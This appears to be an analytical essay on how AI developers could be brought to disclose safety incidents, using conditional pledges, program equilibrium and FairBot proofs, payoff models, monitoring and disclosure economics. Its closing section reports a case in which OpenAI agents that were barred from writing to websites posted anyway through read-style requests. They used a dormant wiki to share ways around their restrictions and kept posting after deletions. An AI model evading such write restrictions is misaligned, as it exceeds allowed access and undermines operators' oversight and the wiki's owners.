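A company that discloses unconditionally can prompt others to disclose without a mediator, provided they are already bound to follow. OpenAI had no public pledge of that kind to rely on when it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Even with pledges, if A discloses unconditionally and B then withdraws, C still sees only one discloser, and A has published alone. Before disclosing, A would want to know the others' thresholds and how firmly they are bound.

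Moving first also gives up bargaining power. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) concede in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* that countries which already act unconditionally may be at a disadvantage because they have less left to offer. OpenAI is in a similar position because it now reports incidents under its own framework whatever its rivals do. It could still offer more, such as firm deadlines for complex cases.

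The developers could instead agree that all their pledges take effect together. Many treaties have a similar entry-into-force clause, which binds no country until a stated number have ratified. The clause removes the circularity because signing is separate from disclosing, so the number of signatures is already fixed by the time a developer has to publish. Kalai and colleagues solve the retailers' problem in a similar way, by letting each advertisement respond to the text of the rival's advertisement but not to the price that results from it.

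*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that separate conditional commitments can be equivalent to a joint agreement. Its example is a plan by American states to award all their electoral votes to whichever presidential candidate wins the national popular vote. Each state commits on its own, on condition that enough others do the same.

Heitzig and colleagues adapted that plan to climate policy. Each country would pass a law setting out what it will do and under what conditions, and the largest set of actions that satisfies all the laws would become binding. In their example, country A offers to match every two gigatonnes of worldwide carbon cuts with one of its own, up to ten a year. Countries B, C and D each offer eight if the world total reaches at least 30. The four countries together offer 34, so every condition holds and all their laws bind at once, without a treaty. The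 researchers also tested the mechanism on simulated countries controlled by learning algorithms. In a simple version of the problem, the countries did significantly better than they did without negotiations, but did not settle on the stable outcomes the theory predicted. The simulations assumed that every country complied, which is a big assumption to make about developers that can hide their incidents.

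An entry-into-force clause should also count only developers whose own pledges take effect on the same day. Suppose the clause counts every signature instead, and only A and E have signed. A must disclose because it needs only one other signatory, but E may stay silent because it needs four. The simplest solution is to give every signatory the same threshold, as the model clause does by requiring two others.

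### Pledges that refer to each other's text

A pledge can also depend on how a rival's pledge is written. Peters and Szentes use the example of a state that exempts another state's residents from income tax if the other state has a "reciprocal" agreement. The other state's law has to be conditional in the same way, because if it granted the exemption unconditionally, the first state would have no reason to grant one in return. Each law therefore has to refer to laws like itself.

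Tennenholtz (2004) formalized this idea in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. One program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and refuses otherwise. As a disclosure pledge, it would read: "We will disclose if our rival's pledge is word for word the same as this one, and otherwise stay silent." If A and B both adopt it, both disclose. If B changes a word, A stays silent, so B can do no better than joint silence, which by assumption is worse for B than joint disclosure. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one.

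The two texts determine a single outcome, so nobody has to choose between consistent outcomes, but the developers still have to adopt the right texts. Two pledges to stay silent whatever happens are also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz shows that suitable programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it gets when the others do their worst. These outcomes could easily include a deal in which one developer reports everything and the other very little.

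Requiring identical texts is also fragile. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a programmer could destroy the cooperation by adding a comment to the code that doesn't change what the program does. If two developers' lawyers drafted the same promise separately, their texts would be very unlikely to match.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) has programs search for a proof instead of comparing texts. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise refuses. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) had looked for outcomes consistent with all the programs' conditions, but Barasz and colleagues objected that there are often several such outcomes or none. Two FairBots always cooperate with each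 other, whereas two "if" pledges are consistent with both silence and disclosure.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Write □X for "X has a proof". The theorem states that if the system can prove □X → X ("if X has a proof, then X is true"), it can prove X itself. Now let A stand for "developer A's program discloses" and B for "developer B's program discloses". The derivation takes five lines:

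1. □A → B and □B → A, because each program discloses if it finds a proof that the other will.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), which combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of a joint statement yields a proof of each part.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L, constructed to be equivalent to "if L has a proof, then X". If L had a proof, the system could verify that fact and combine it with L to prove X. By assumption, X is true if it has a proof. Therefore, if L has a proof, X is true. This is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L, and X follows.

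Two FairBots both disclose because each searches for a proof that the other will disclose, and stays silent only if it finds none. Suppose instead that each program stays silent if it can prove that the other will stay silent, and otherwise discloses. Then both stay silent, even though disclosure is now the default. The proof is the same five lines, with "stays silent" in place of "discloses".

FairBot never cooperates with a program that does not cooperate with it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the same assumption when it repeats the derivation. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, so it avoids the fragility of Tennenholtz's program.

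The obvious objection is that rivals cannot inspect a company the way they could inspect a program. Nobody can prove from a developer's documents that its lawyers will approve a report next spring. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that even for AI agents, it may be impractical to reveal their source code or their strategies for making commitments, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

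Work on bounded programs addresses a narrower objection, that no real agent can search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues describe a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a fixed length. If the limit is high enough, two of these programs still cooperate, by a bounded version of Löb's theorem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* develops such a theorem for agents with limited resources. These results make the idea more practical for software, but they don't make a company's decisions readable in the way a program's code is.

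Simulation comes a little closer. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so two programs that behave alike are treated the same. The simplest version never finishes, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. One solution is for each program to disclose outright in, say, 5% of cases, and otherwise to run the other program and copy its decision. If both programs work this way, the chain lasts 20 steps on average and always ends in a decision to disclose, which every program in the chain then copies. Each program in effect moves first, unconditionally, 5% of the time, and against a rival that never discloses it stays silent the other 95%.

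Cooper and colleagues suggest that the general model can represent "mutually transparent institutions" as well as AI agents. A developer might predict a rival's behaviour from its published policies and past reports, without proving anything. However, such predictions would be least reliable for secretive rivals, which most need a conditional pledge to get them to disclose.

Developers can get much of the benefit from an ordinary contract. A rival can read the contract even though it can't see how the company makes decisions, and a court can enforce the contract if an auditor finds a breach. Kalai and colleagues count legal contracts as conditional commitments because each party's commitment to honour the contract depends on the other's.

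Peters and Szentes prove that when parties hold private information, as developers do about their unreported incidents, contracts that refer to each other can in general support fewer outcomes than a central designer could. Letting the parties reveal information conditionally can help. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which players can reach an efficient outcome this way, but not by revealing information unconditionally.

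## Whether sharing pays, with and without a pledge

A contract between developers only helps if they want to sign it. That depends on how much a developer loses by reporting an incident and how much others gain from the report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B each have one incident. If A reports its incident, B gains 3 because it can look for the same fault in its own systems, while A loses 1 in staff time and embarrassment. If B stays silent, A also loses business worth 4 to B, because customers conclude that A is the more dangerous company. The same numbers apply with A and B swapped.

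If both disclose, each gains 3 from the other's report and loses 1 by disclosing its own, for a net payoff of 2. No customers switch, since both companies have admitted to the same thing. If only A discloses, A loses 1 by disclosing and 4 from customers switching to B, for a payoff of −5. B gains 3 from A's report and 4 from the new customers, for a payoff of 7. If neither discloses, both get 0. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

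| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| A stays silent | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 5 if it stays silent. It gets 7 instead of 2 if B discloses, and 0 instead of −5 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both stay silent and get nothing, although each would get 2 if both disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

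Trusting B more would not lead A to disclose. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analyse a general version of this game and list five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate. One is confidence that the other company will cooperate. The other four concern payoffs: more to gain from cooperating together, less to lose from cooperating alone, less to gain from exploiting the other company, and a worse result if nobody cooperates. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B discloses. A's expected payoff is 2p − 5(1 − p) = 7p − 5 from disclosing and 7p from staying silent. Silence is better by 5 for every value of p, so unless the payoffs change, A stays silent even if it is certain that B will disclose.

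An enforceable mutual pledge removes the two outcomes in which one developer discloses alone. Suppose the pledge obliges developers A and B to disclose only once both have signed. If B signs, A gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 0 either way, because its signature alone doesn't oblige it to disclose. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it never leaves A worse off than refusing and sometimes leaves it better off.

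The word "weakly" matters, because if A is sure that B will refuse, A has no reason to sign. Any cost of signing makes this worse. If legal fees are 0.1, A signs only if it thinks B's chance of signing is above 5%.

### Unequal numbers of incidents

Now suppose A has ten incidents and B has one, and the pledge obliges both to disclose everything. A gains 3 from B's report and loses 10 by disclosing its own, for a net of −7. B gains 30 and loses 1, for a net of 29. If A has *a* incidents and B has *b*, A's net is 3*b* − *a*. A therefore signs only if it has at most three times as many incidents as B, so a developer that refuses is the one with more incidents for the other to learn from.

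Even that limit is generous, because it assumes customers don't mind that A published ten reports and B only one. Suppose each report A publishes beyond B's total shifts business worth 4 from A to B, as A's lone report did in the first example. A then gets 3*b* − *a* − 4(*a* − *b*) = 7*b* − 5*a*, and signs only if it has at most 1.4 times as many reports as B. If A had ten incidents and B had one, A would get −43 and B would get 65.

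In both versions, the two developers together gain 22, so B could afford to compensate A. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation becomes more likely in such cases if the parties can redistribute the gains. In the version where customers don't switch, B could pay A any amount between 7 and 29 and both would still be better off. A price of 2 per report splits the gains equally. The author receives 2 for a report that cost 1, and the reader pays 2 for a report worth 3, so each gains 1 on each of the eleven reports.

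If B pays per report, a trivial report earns A 2 and takes almost no effort to write, so A could split one incident into several reports or send B many minor ones. B would need some right to reject reports, which would lead to arguments about what each one was worth. It would also be awkward to explain publicly why the more careful developer was paying the one with the worse record.

A cap on the number of reports removes the need for payments. If no developer has to report more than three incidents, A gets 3 − 3 = 0 and B gets 9 − 1 = 8, so A is just willing to sign. With a cap of two, A gets 1 and B gets 5, but eight of A's incidents stay private and the joint gain falls from 22 to 6. A would also have to report its most serious incidents first, and only A knows which those are.

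Developers may be more willing to sign before anyone knows how many incidents each will have. If each thinks it is equally likely to have ten incidents or one, and the other the reverse, each expects (−7 + 29) ÷ 2 = 11, and both sign. After its first few incidents, A will regret signing, so the pledge has to be hard to leave. The model clause also helps by excluding earlier incidents, which developers already know about. None of this helps with a developer that expects a worse record than its rivals every year.

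### Five developers, some of them outside

With more developers, each report has more readers, but staying silent also becomes more attractive. Suppose five developers have one incident each and all reports are public. Each silent developer takes 1 unit of business from each developer that discloses, so a lone discloser still loses 4 units of business. If *k* developers disclose, each of them gets 3(*k* − 1) − 1 − (5 − *k*) = 4*k* − 9. Each silent developer gets 3*k* from the reports and *k* in business, or 4*k*.

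| Developers disclosing | Each discloser gets | Each silent developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 11 | n/a |

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) uses the same kind of game for companies deciding whether to tell each other about security breaches. In its simplest example, there are N companies, and each report gives every other company a gain G and the reporting company a loss L. Full disclosure is then better for the group than full silence if G is greater than L ÷ (N − 1). With five companies and a gain of 3, sharing is worthwhile for the group as long as the loss from each report is less than 12. With two companies, the limit is 3. A larger group can therefore benefit from sharing even when each report carries a larger loss, although each member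 still has a reason to withhold its own.

In the table, two disclosers lose 1 each, but three gain 3 each. Three is therefore the smallest group worth joining, which is a reason for the model clause to require two other signatories. But signing is no longer weakly dominant. Once A, B and C have signed, D gets 12 by staying out and only 7 by joining. Even if all five have signed, each would do better by leaving, getting 16 instead of 11. The group stops shrinking at three, because if one of the last three leaves, the other two are released and the leaver gets 0 instead of 3.

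If the pledge requires all five developers, one that leaves loses its whole 11, so nobody who signs wants to leave. But a single refusal then stops all sharing. Several early experiments on public goods let any participant veto the result, and *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) summarises one of them as finding that unanimity seems to lower contributions. A developer drafting a pledge has to choose between letting rivals stay outside and read the reports without contributing, and letting a single rival block the reports altogether.

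### What rivals learn besides safety

A report that exposes trade secrets can also help a rival commercially. If A's and B's reports reveal equally valuable secrets, the losses and gains cancel out and each still gets 2. But if only A has a secret worth taking, and B can use it to win 3 of A's profits, mutual disclosure gives A 2 − 3 = −1 and B 2 + 3 = 5, so A won't sign. B could pay A, or the reports could leave out the commercial detail, as Kolt and colleagues proposed, though this helps only if the lesson makes sense without it.

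Competition could also reduce the gain of 3. If both developers fix the same fault, neither gains an advantage, and customers may get safer systems for the same price. If customers capture two-thirds of the benefit, each developer keeps 1, which only just covers the cost of its own report. Disclosure would still be worthwhile, but the developers would gain nothing by pledging it.

Economists have long disagreed about whether competitors gain from sharing information, though most of the older work concerns demand rather than accidents. In the model in Gal-Or (1985), *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, each company privately observes a signal of how strong demand will be, decides how much of it to reveal, and then chooses its output. In the only equilibrium, no company reveals anything. But Kirby (1988), in *Trade Associations as Information Exchange Mechanisms*, found that when each company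 shares only if the others do, sharing is an equilibrium and leaves every company better off, provided production costs rise steeply enough with output. Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, combined nearly all the models in this literature into one and argued that a few simple principles explain the conflicting results.

In these models, whether companies benefit from sharing can depend on the details of competition, which is reason for some suspicion of the numbers in the incident model. But we can't use these models to predict whether AI developers would share incidents, because they are about demand forecasts, which don't embarrass the company that made them or help a rival prevent an accident.

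Research on sharing computer security information is closer to the subject, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that the incentives in AI safety can have a similar structure. Two of the main models differ on what a company does with its rival's information. In one, from Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, the information can replace some of the company's own spending on security. An AI developer might similarly do less testing of its own if it could rely on its competitors' reports. Naghizadeh and Liu summarise the model as showing that a legal requirement to share reduces security spending but may still leave society better off, and that companies won't share voluntarily without some further incentive. One such incentive is to charge each member of a sharing group for the losses of another member.

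Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, allow for the possibility that sharing wins customers by making a company look serious about security. If that effect is strong enough, one company's sharing can lead the other to share and spend more. In the incident model, A's loss of 4 would become a gain. If that gain were more than 1, A would disclose unilaterally, without a pledge.

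Much therefore depends on how customers react to an admission. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies which found that companies' market value fell after they announced security breaches. This partly supports the pessimistic assumption, but investors were learning about the breach as well as the company's willingness to admit it, and they would presumably have marked down the shares if somebody else had revealed it. The fall in value would also include the cost of repairs, which a silent company has to pay too. The right comparison for A is between admitting an incident and successfully hiding it, which studies of announced breaches can't provide.

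### Making readers contribute

A reciprocity rule directly discourages free-riding by letting only developers that contribute reports read the pooled ones. *Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare* (Vives, 1990) compares this kind of rule with one that lets every member of a trade association see the pool. It finds that exclusion preserves the incentive to share but open access destroys it, because a company that can read everything anyway gains nothing by adding its own information.

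Vives assumed so many small companies that none could affect the market alone, which is very different from having five AI developers. Exclusion is also not necessary in every market. *The Perils of Sharing Information in a Trade Association* studies retailers that buy from the same manufacturer and exchange sales forecasts. When the wholesale price is set independently of the exchange, they have an incentive to share with or without exclusion. In the incident model, though, a developer gains nothing from its own report, so it has no such incentive under open access.

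The next table goes back to two developers, A and B, with one incident each, and shows what happens if A reports and B does not. If both report, each gets 2 under all three arrangements, and if neither does, each gets 0.

| Who learns of A's report | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can read it | −5 | 7 |
| Only contributors can read it, but customers hear that A had an incident | −5 | 4 |
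| Only contributors can read it, and customers hear nothing | −1 | 0 |

In the middle row, excluding B from the report isn't enough to make it contribute. B loses the lesson but keeps the customers, so it gets 4, more than the 2 it would get by contributing. When the pool is also confidential, B gets nothing by staying silent. A's decision then depends on p, the probability it assigns to B contributing. Contributing is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 to A, so A contributes if p is above one-third. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem, in which trust does help and neither developer needs an enforceable pledge.

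With five developers, exclusion can work without confidentiality if enough of them have joined. If four are contributing, the fifth keeps 4 in custom by staying out but would get 11 by joining. If only one is contributing, a second developer gets 1 by staying out and −1 by joining. The pool therefore has to reach a certain size before developers have a reason to join without a pledge, and a pledge could bring it to that size.

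A reciprocity rule is much better at making developers join than at making them report everything. A, with its ten incidents, can submit one, read B's report and get 3 − 1 = 2, instead of the −7 it would get from full disclosure. The pool gains a member, but nine of A's incidents go unreported. The rule would also shut out a developer with no incidents, because it has nothing to contribute. The rule could count an audited record as a contribution, as the model clause does, but the arrangement would then depend on an auditor again.

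Exclusion also wastes information. Letting one more developer read a report costs almost nothing, and the excluded developer might be the one about to repeat the accident. One compromise is to sell access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, lists tiered access and membership fees as options for an AI information-sharing body, and incentives to participate as a subject for further work. To keep developers contributing, the fee would have to be higher than the cost of reporting. If four developers contribute to a confidential pool, a fifth that contributes receives reports worth 12 and bears a reporting cost of 1, for a net gain of 11. If it can buy the same four reports for less than 1, it will pay and keep its own incident to itself.

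### Dealing with the same rivals every year

The calculations so far treat disclosure as a single decision, but the same few developers will have incidents year after year, so each can stop reporting if another does. Suppose A and B both report every year until one of them fails to, after which neither ever reports again. Let δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. If both keep reporting, B's payoffs are worth 2 ÷ (1 − δ) today. If B stays silent this year, it gets 7 now and nothing afterwards. B does at least as well by reporting if 2 ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 7, which requires δ to be at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

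That isn't very demanding for an ordinary company. But δ also reflects the chance that the arrangement will still matter next year, and some developers may doubt that it will. Askell and colleagues observe that rapid AI progress makes the game more like one that companies play only once. A developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals within two years has little reason to worry that they will stop sharing.

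Even without the threat of punishment, A has a reason to keep reporting, because B's engineers may be able to build on its report and send back a fix. If there is an even chance that they will find one worth 3 to A, A's expected return from reporting is 1.5. That is more than the 1 A gives up by reporting confidentially, but less than the 5 it gives up by disclosing publicly.

Retaliation is a weaker threat when silence is hard to interpret. Suppose A discovers B's concealment in a given year with probability α. Concealing gains B 5 now but risks the future of the arrangement, which is worth 2δ ÷ (1 − δ). B keeps reporting only if α × 2δ ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 5. If δ is 0.9, the future is worth 18, and A needs at least a 28% chance of catching B. If δ is 0.8, the future is worth 8, and A needs at least a 63% chance. Those are high detection rates for incidents like the three at Anthropic,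 which neither the company nor the victims noticed for months.

False accusations are a problem too. If each honest developer has a 5% chance each year of wrongly appearing to have hidden something, a pair will have a false alarm about once every ten years. Permanent retaliation would then end the arrangement even though both had kept their word. Askell and colleagues mention forgiveness as a way to stop such mistakes from starting a cycle of distrust. They also warn that if an agreement is unclear, there is no sharp line between keeping it and breaking it.

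Naghizadeh and Liu show how to use an unreliable monitor without every false alarm ending the agreement. The monitor publicly labels each company honest or dishonest. With probability α, it catches a company that conceals information, and with probability ε, it wrongly labels an honest company dishonest. In their two-company example, if the monitor labels only one company dishonest, that company's future payoffs fall and the other's rise by the same amount. If both get the same label, their payoffs don't change. Two honest companies are equally likely to be mislabeled, so on average neither loses.

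Their payoff table matches the one for A and B above if G is 7 and L is 5. The adjustment then has to be 5 ÷ (α − ε). A monitor that catches 90% of concealment and wrongly flags 10% of honest companies requires an adjustment of 6.25. A monitor with rates of 60% and 40% requires 25, but the whole future arrangement is worth only 18 when δ is 0.9, so a flagged developer would rather quit than accept the adjustment. An inaccurate monitor can still support disclosure, but only among very patient developers.

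Three or more companies can also manage without an official monitor. Each privately judges whether the others are reporting honestly, then announces its judgment. A company's own payoff never depends on the judgment it announces, so it gains nothing by lying about a rival. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that with either form of monitoring, sufficiently patient companies can get close to the payoffs of full disclosure.

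The proof shows that such an equilibrium exists, but not that companies would reach it, since permanent silence is also an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that monitoring is free and that companies form their opinions of each other independently. But AI developers that read the same newspapers and use the same testing contractor would often be wrong about a rival at the same time.

### Assurance contracts and an experiment

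An assurance contract, also called a provision-point mechanism by economists, extends the mutual pledge to a larger group. An organiser sets a target, participants promise to contribute if the group reaches it, and nobody owes anything if it doesn't. This removes the fear of being the only contributor. In the five-developer model, a target of three means that no developer discloses in a group of one or two, where it would lose by disclosing.

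Some assurance contracts, called dominant assurance contracts, add a payment to make signing more attractive. In the two-developer case, an organiser could promise 0.5 to any developer that signs when the other does not. Signing would then give A 2 instead of 0 if B signs, and 0.5 instead of 0 if B refuses, so A does better by signing either way. If both developers reason this way, both sign and the organiser pays nothing. The payment addresses the fear that others won't sign, but it doesn't stop a fourth developer from staying out once three have signed, because that developer still gets 12 by staying out and only 7 by signing.

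The main difficulty is setting the target, since Reischmann notes that contributions can be lost if the organiser sets it too high. The conditional contribution mechanism described earlier avoids this by letting participants set their own conditions. If four developers each agree to share if three others do, they can go ahead without the fifth and earn 7 each.

Reischmann considers provision-point mechanisms better suited to goods that are useful only above a certain amount, such as a bridge. Incident reports differ because even one can teach other developers something. But the developers who disclose do need a group of a minimum size, because in the five-developer model they lose money if fewer than three disclose. In field and laboratory studies that Reischmann reviews, provision-point mechanisms raised more than voluntary giving, including in a project to fund green energy.

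Reischmann's experiment compared the conditional mechanism with voluntary contributions among 195 people, mostly students, at Heidelberg University. They played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds, without knowing who else was in their group. In each round, everyone received 10 points and either kept them all or put them all into a common project. Each contribution gave 6 points to every member of the group, including the contributor. A player who contributed ended up with 4 points fewer than by keeping the points, whatever the others did. But if all five contributed, each ended the round with 30 points, compared with 10 if nobody did.

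In the voluntary groups, players chose whether to contribute. In the conditional groups, each player either refused to contribute or named the minimum number of other contributors they required, from 0 to 4. A computer then applied the mechanism's rule and made the selected players contribute.

Reischmann ran both versions in two settings. In one, everyone benefited from the project and knew that the others did too. In the other, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from it, and nobody knew which of the others were in that position. The table shows how often the players who stood to benefit contributed in the last ten rounds.

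| Setting | Conditional | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, and all players know it | 93% | 60% |
| Some may not benefit, and nobody knows who | 81% | 53% |

Both differences are statistically significant. The two mechanisms started at similar levels, at least when everyone benefited, but voluntary contributions then declined, as they usually do in such experiments. Conditional contributions did not decline from the first half to the second, and rose when everyone benefited. If developers behaved like the students, we would expect voluntary disclosures like those of summer 2026 to become rarer, but five companies under political scrutiny are very different from students.

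The theory predicted groups' final outcomes better than the choices that led to them. It assumes that players eventually avoid the "exploitable" numbers described earlier, but only 41% of the choices in one setting and 53% in the other were both unexploitable and at least as good for the player as the previous choice. Still, 14 of the 20 conditional groups settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient.

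In the setting where some players might not benefit, contributions fell sharply in the final rounds. Some players tried to free-ride on a group that was already cooperating, which could make the arrangement collapse because the others' conditions were no longer met. A developer that quits a disclosure pledge just before a difficult product launch could make the pledge collapse in the same way.

The experiment left out most of what makes incident reporting difficult. The computer enforced every promise, nobody could hide a contribution they owed, and free-riders didn't win customers from contributors. Everyone who benefited gained the same amount, whereas developers can differ greatly in how many incidents they have to admit. The results therefore suggest that people can use conditional promises sensibly when someone else does the counting and enforces the result.

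Developers might also do better if they sign one after another rather than all at once. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) reports that most earlier experiments found sequential contributions significantly more effective than simultaneous ones. In the five-developer model with a target of three, the first two can sign without yet owing a report. The next developer knows that its signature will bring the pledge into force. It gets 3 if it signs, and 0 if it declines and nobody else signs in its place. It might still decline, hoping another developer will sign, because a developer that stays outside a group of three gets 12.

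## What a developer's silence can show

A developer that hasn't signed a disclosure pledge publishes nothing because it has no obligation to. When a signatory publishes nothing, the other signatories have to work out whether it had no incidents, is hiding some, or failed to notice them. These cases look the same from outside, but only hiding incidents breaks a promise to report whatever the developer discovers.

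An argument in economics called unravelling implies that developers shouldn't be able to hide bad records for long. Those with good records will publish them to stand out. People will then take silence as a sign of a bad record, which pushes more developers to publish until only the one with the worst record stays silent.

### How silence unravels

Suppose eleven developers have had 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 incidents. Customers know the range but not which developer has which count. The argument needs four premises:

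- Each developer knows its own count, and customers know that it does.
- It can prove the count.
- Publishing the proof costs nothing.
- Customers prefer developers with fewer incidents, and assume that a silent developer has the average count of all those still silent.

If all eleven stay silent, customers assume each has had 5 incidents. Developers with 0 to 4 look worse than they are, so they publish. The rest now average 7.5, so those with 5, 6 and 7 publish too. That leaves three developers with an average of 9. The one with 8 publishes, and then the one with 9 does too, because customers would otherwise assume it had 9.5. The developer with 10 gains nothing by publishing, but customers can work out its count anyway.

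*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes this effect for companies that know more than their customers about what they sell. If it worked for AI incidents, nearly all developers would disclose unilaterally and wouldn't need a pledge. But the result changes greatly if any of the first three premises fails.

Suppose the burden of publishing is as bad for a developer as customers believing it had two more incidents. This burden includes only things like staff time, exposed trade secrets and lawsuits, because customers punish silence too. Developers with 0 to 2 incidents publish first, then those with 3 and 4, and then the one with 5. The remaining five average 8 incidents. The developer with 6 gains nothing by publishing, because 6 plus a burden of 2 is also 8, so the process stops there. If the burden were equivalent to 5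 incidents, even the developer with none would have no reason to publish.

Now suppose publishing is free, but nobody can check the counts. Every developer claims a clean record, so customers ignore the claims and go back to assuming 5 incidents for everyone. Real incident reports come close to this case. A developer can use a log to prove that a break-in happened, but it can't prove that nothing else did. If it has had two incidents, it can prove that it had at least two, but it would much rather prove that it had at most two. Unravelling has to start with the developers that have the best records, and they can't prove how few incidents they have had.

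Finally, suppose proof is free and convincing, but half of all developers have never searched their logs, and customers can't tell which half. A developer that hasn't searched has 5 incidents on average and nothing to publish. Those that have searched publish counts of 0 to 5 and hide anything higher. Out of every 22 developers, 11 haven't searched and have 55 incidents between them, while 5 have searched and are hiding counts of 6 to 10, which add up to 40. Customers therefore assume that each silent developer has 95 ÷ 16, or 5.94, incidents, even one that has 10. Even if only a tenth of developers haven't searched, those that find 8 or more incidents still do better by hiding them.

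| Change to the premises | Who stays silent | What customers assume about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | The developer with 10 | 10 |
| Publishing costs as much as two more incidents | Those with 6 to 10 | 8 each |
| Nobody can check the counts | Nobody, but all claim 0 | 5 each |
| Half of developers have never searched | Those that haven't searched, and those that found 6 to 10 | 5.94 each |

### A duty that rewards not looking

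A pledge to report every discovery stops developers from hiding what they find, but it also gives them a reason to investigate less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this effect for companies that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. Customers don't know how harmful a product is, what the research costs or whether the company did any. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers think less of a product when the company is silent, but only somewhat less, because the company may never have done the research. If disclosure is mandatory, the company has to publish whatever it learns.

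For example, if half of developers have searched their logs and disclosure is voluntary, a developer that searches can publish a count of 5 or less and stay silent about a higher one. Customers assume that a silent developer has had 5.94 incidents. Averaged over all eleven possible counts, they assume 4.06 for a developer that searches, which is 1.88 fewer than for one that doesn't. If disclosure is mandatory, a developer that searches has to publish its true count, which averages 5. Customers also assume 5 for a developer that hasn't searched, so searching doesn't lower the number they assume on average.

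In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies still benefit from research under mandatory disclosure, because knowing a product's risk helps them set a better price. A developer would similarly want to find faults so that it could fix them. But research is worth less to companies when they must publish the results, so they do less of it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, because companies publish more of what they know under mandatory disclosure but learn more under voluntary disclosure.

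The conclusion holds if companies pay nothing for the harm, or pay only when they were careless. If they always compensate customers in full, customers stop caring about the risk and the two disclosure rules are equivalent. That equivalence would not carry over to incident reports, because compensating a customer gives other developers no information about the incident.

Two other features of the model make its case for voluntary disclosure much weaker for AI incidents. Polinsky and Shavell assume that every company makes a different product, so they don't have to consider how one company's results might affect another. But those effects are the main reason for sharing incident reports. Voluntary disclosure can also be the better rule in their model because it leads companies to publish good news more often. But other developers learn from the bad news, which companies would still withhold.

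A duty to disclose incidents could still lead developers to look less hard for them. Anthropic's review of its logs in July is some evidence that a developer may look anyway, but Anthropic then chose to publish, so the prospect of publicity evidently didn't deter it. A duty would mainly discourage developers that fear publicity more.

The best reply is to have developers promise to investigate as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell themselves say that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. But they also give examples of how limited testing rules are in practice. American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. They must expose mattresses to a flame for 30 minutes, but needn't test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. Developers who promised to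 run certain checks on their AI agents would likewise have little reason to run others.

### The German wiki incident

The dormant wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked was DSEwiki, a 25-year-old programming site that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and three colleagues reconstructed the activity from the wiki's edit history. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026), they report about 17,000 edits on DSEwiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites the agents used. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DSEwiki.

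The agents had timed tasks that involved looking up facts online. OpenAI had blocked them from writing to websites, but they found that they could post using the kind of request a browser normally sends to read a page, according to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026). Many agents had the same questions as earlier ones, so they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

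| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first succeed in posting on DSEwiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them |
| 16 June | Posting surges, with about 13,000 edits in a week |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's office network first appear on the wiki |
| 22 June | Posting stops, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July |
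| Late August | The researchers find the pages |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |
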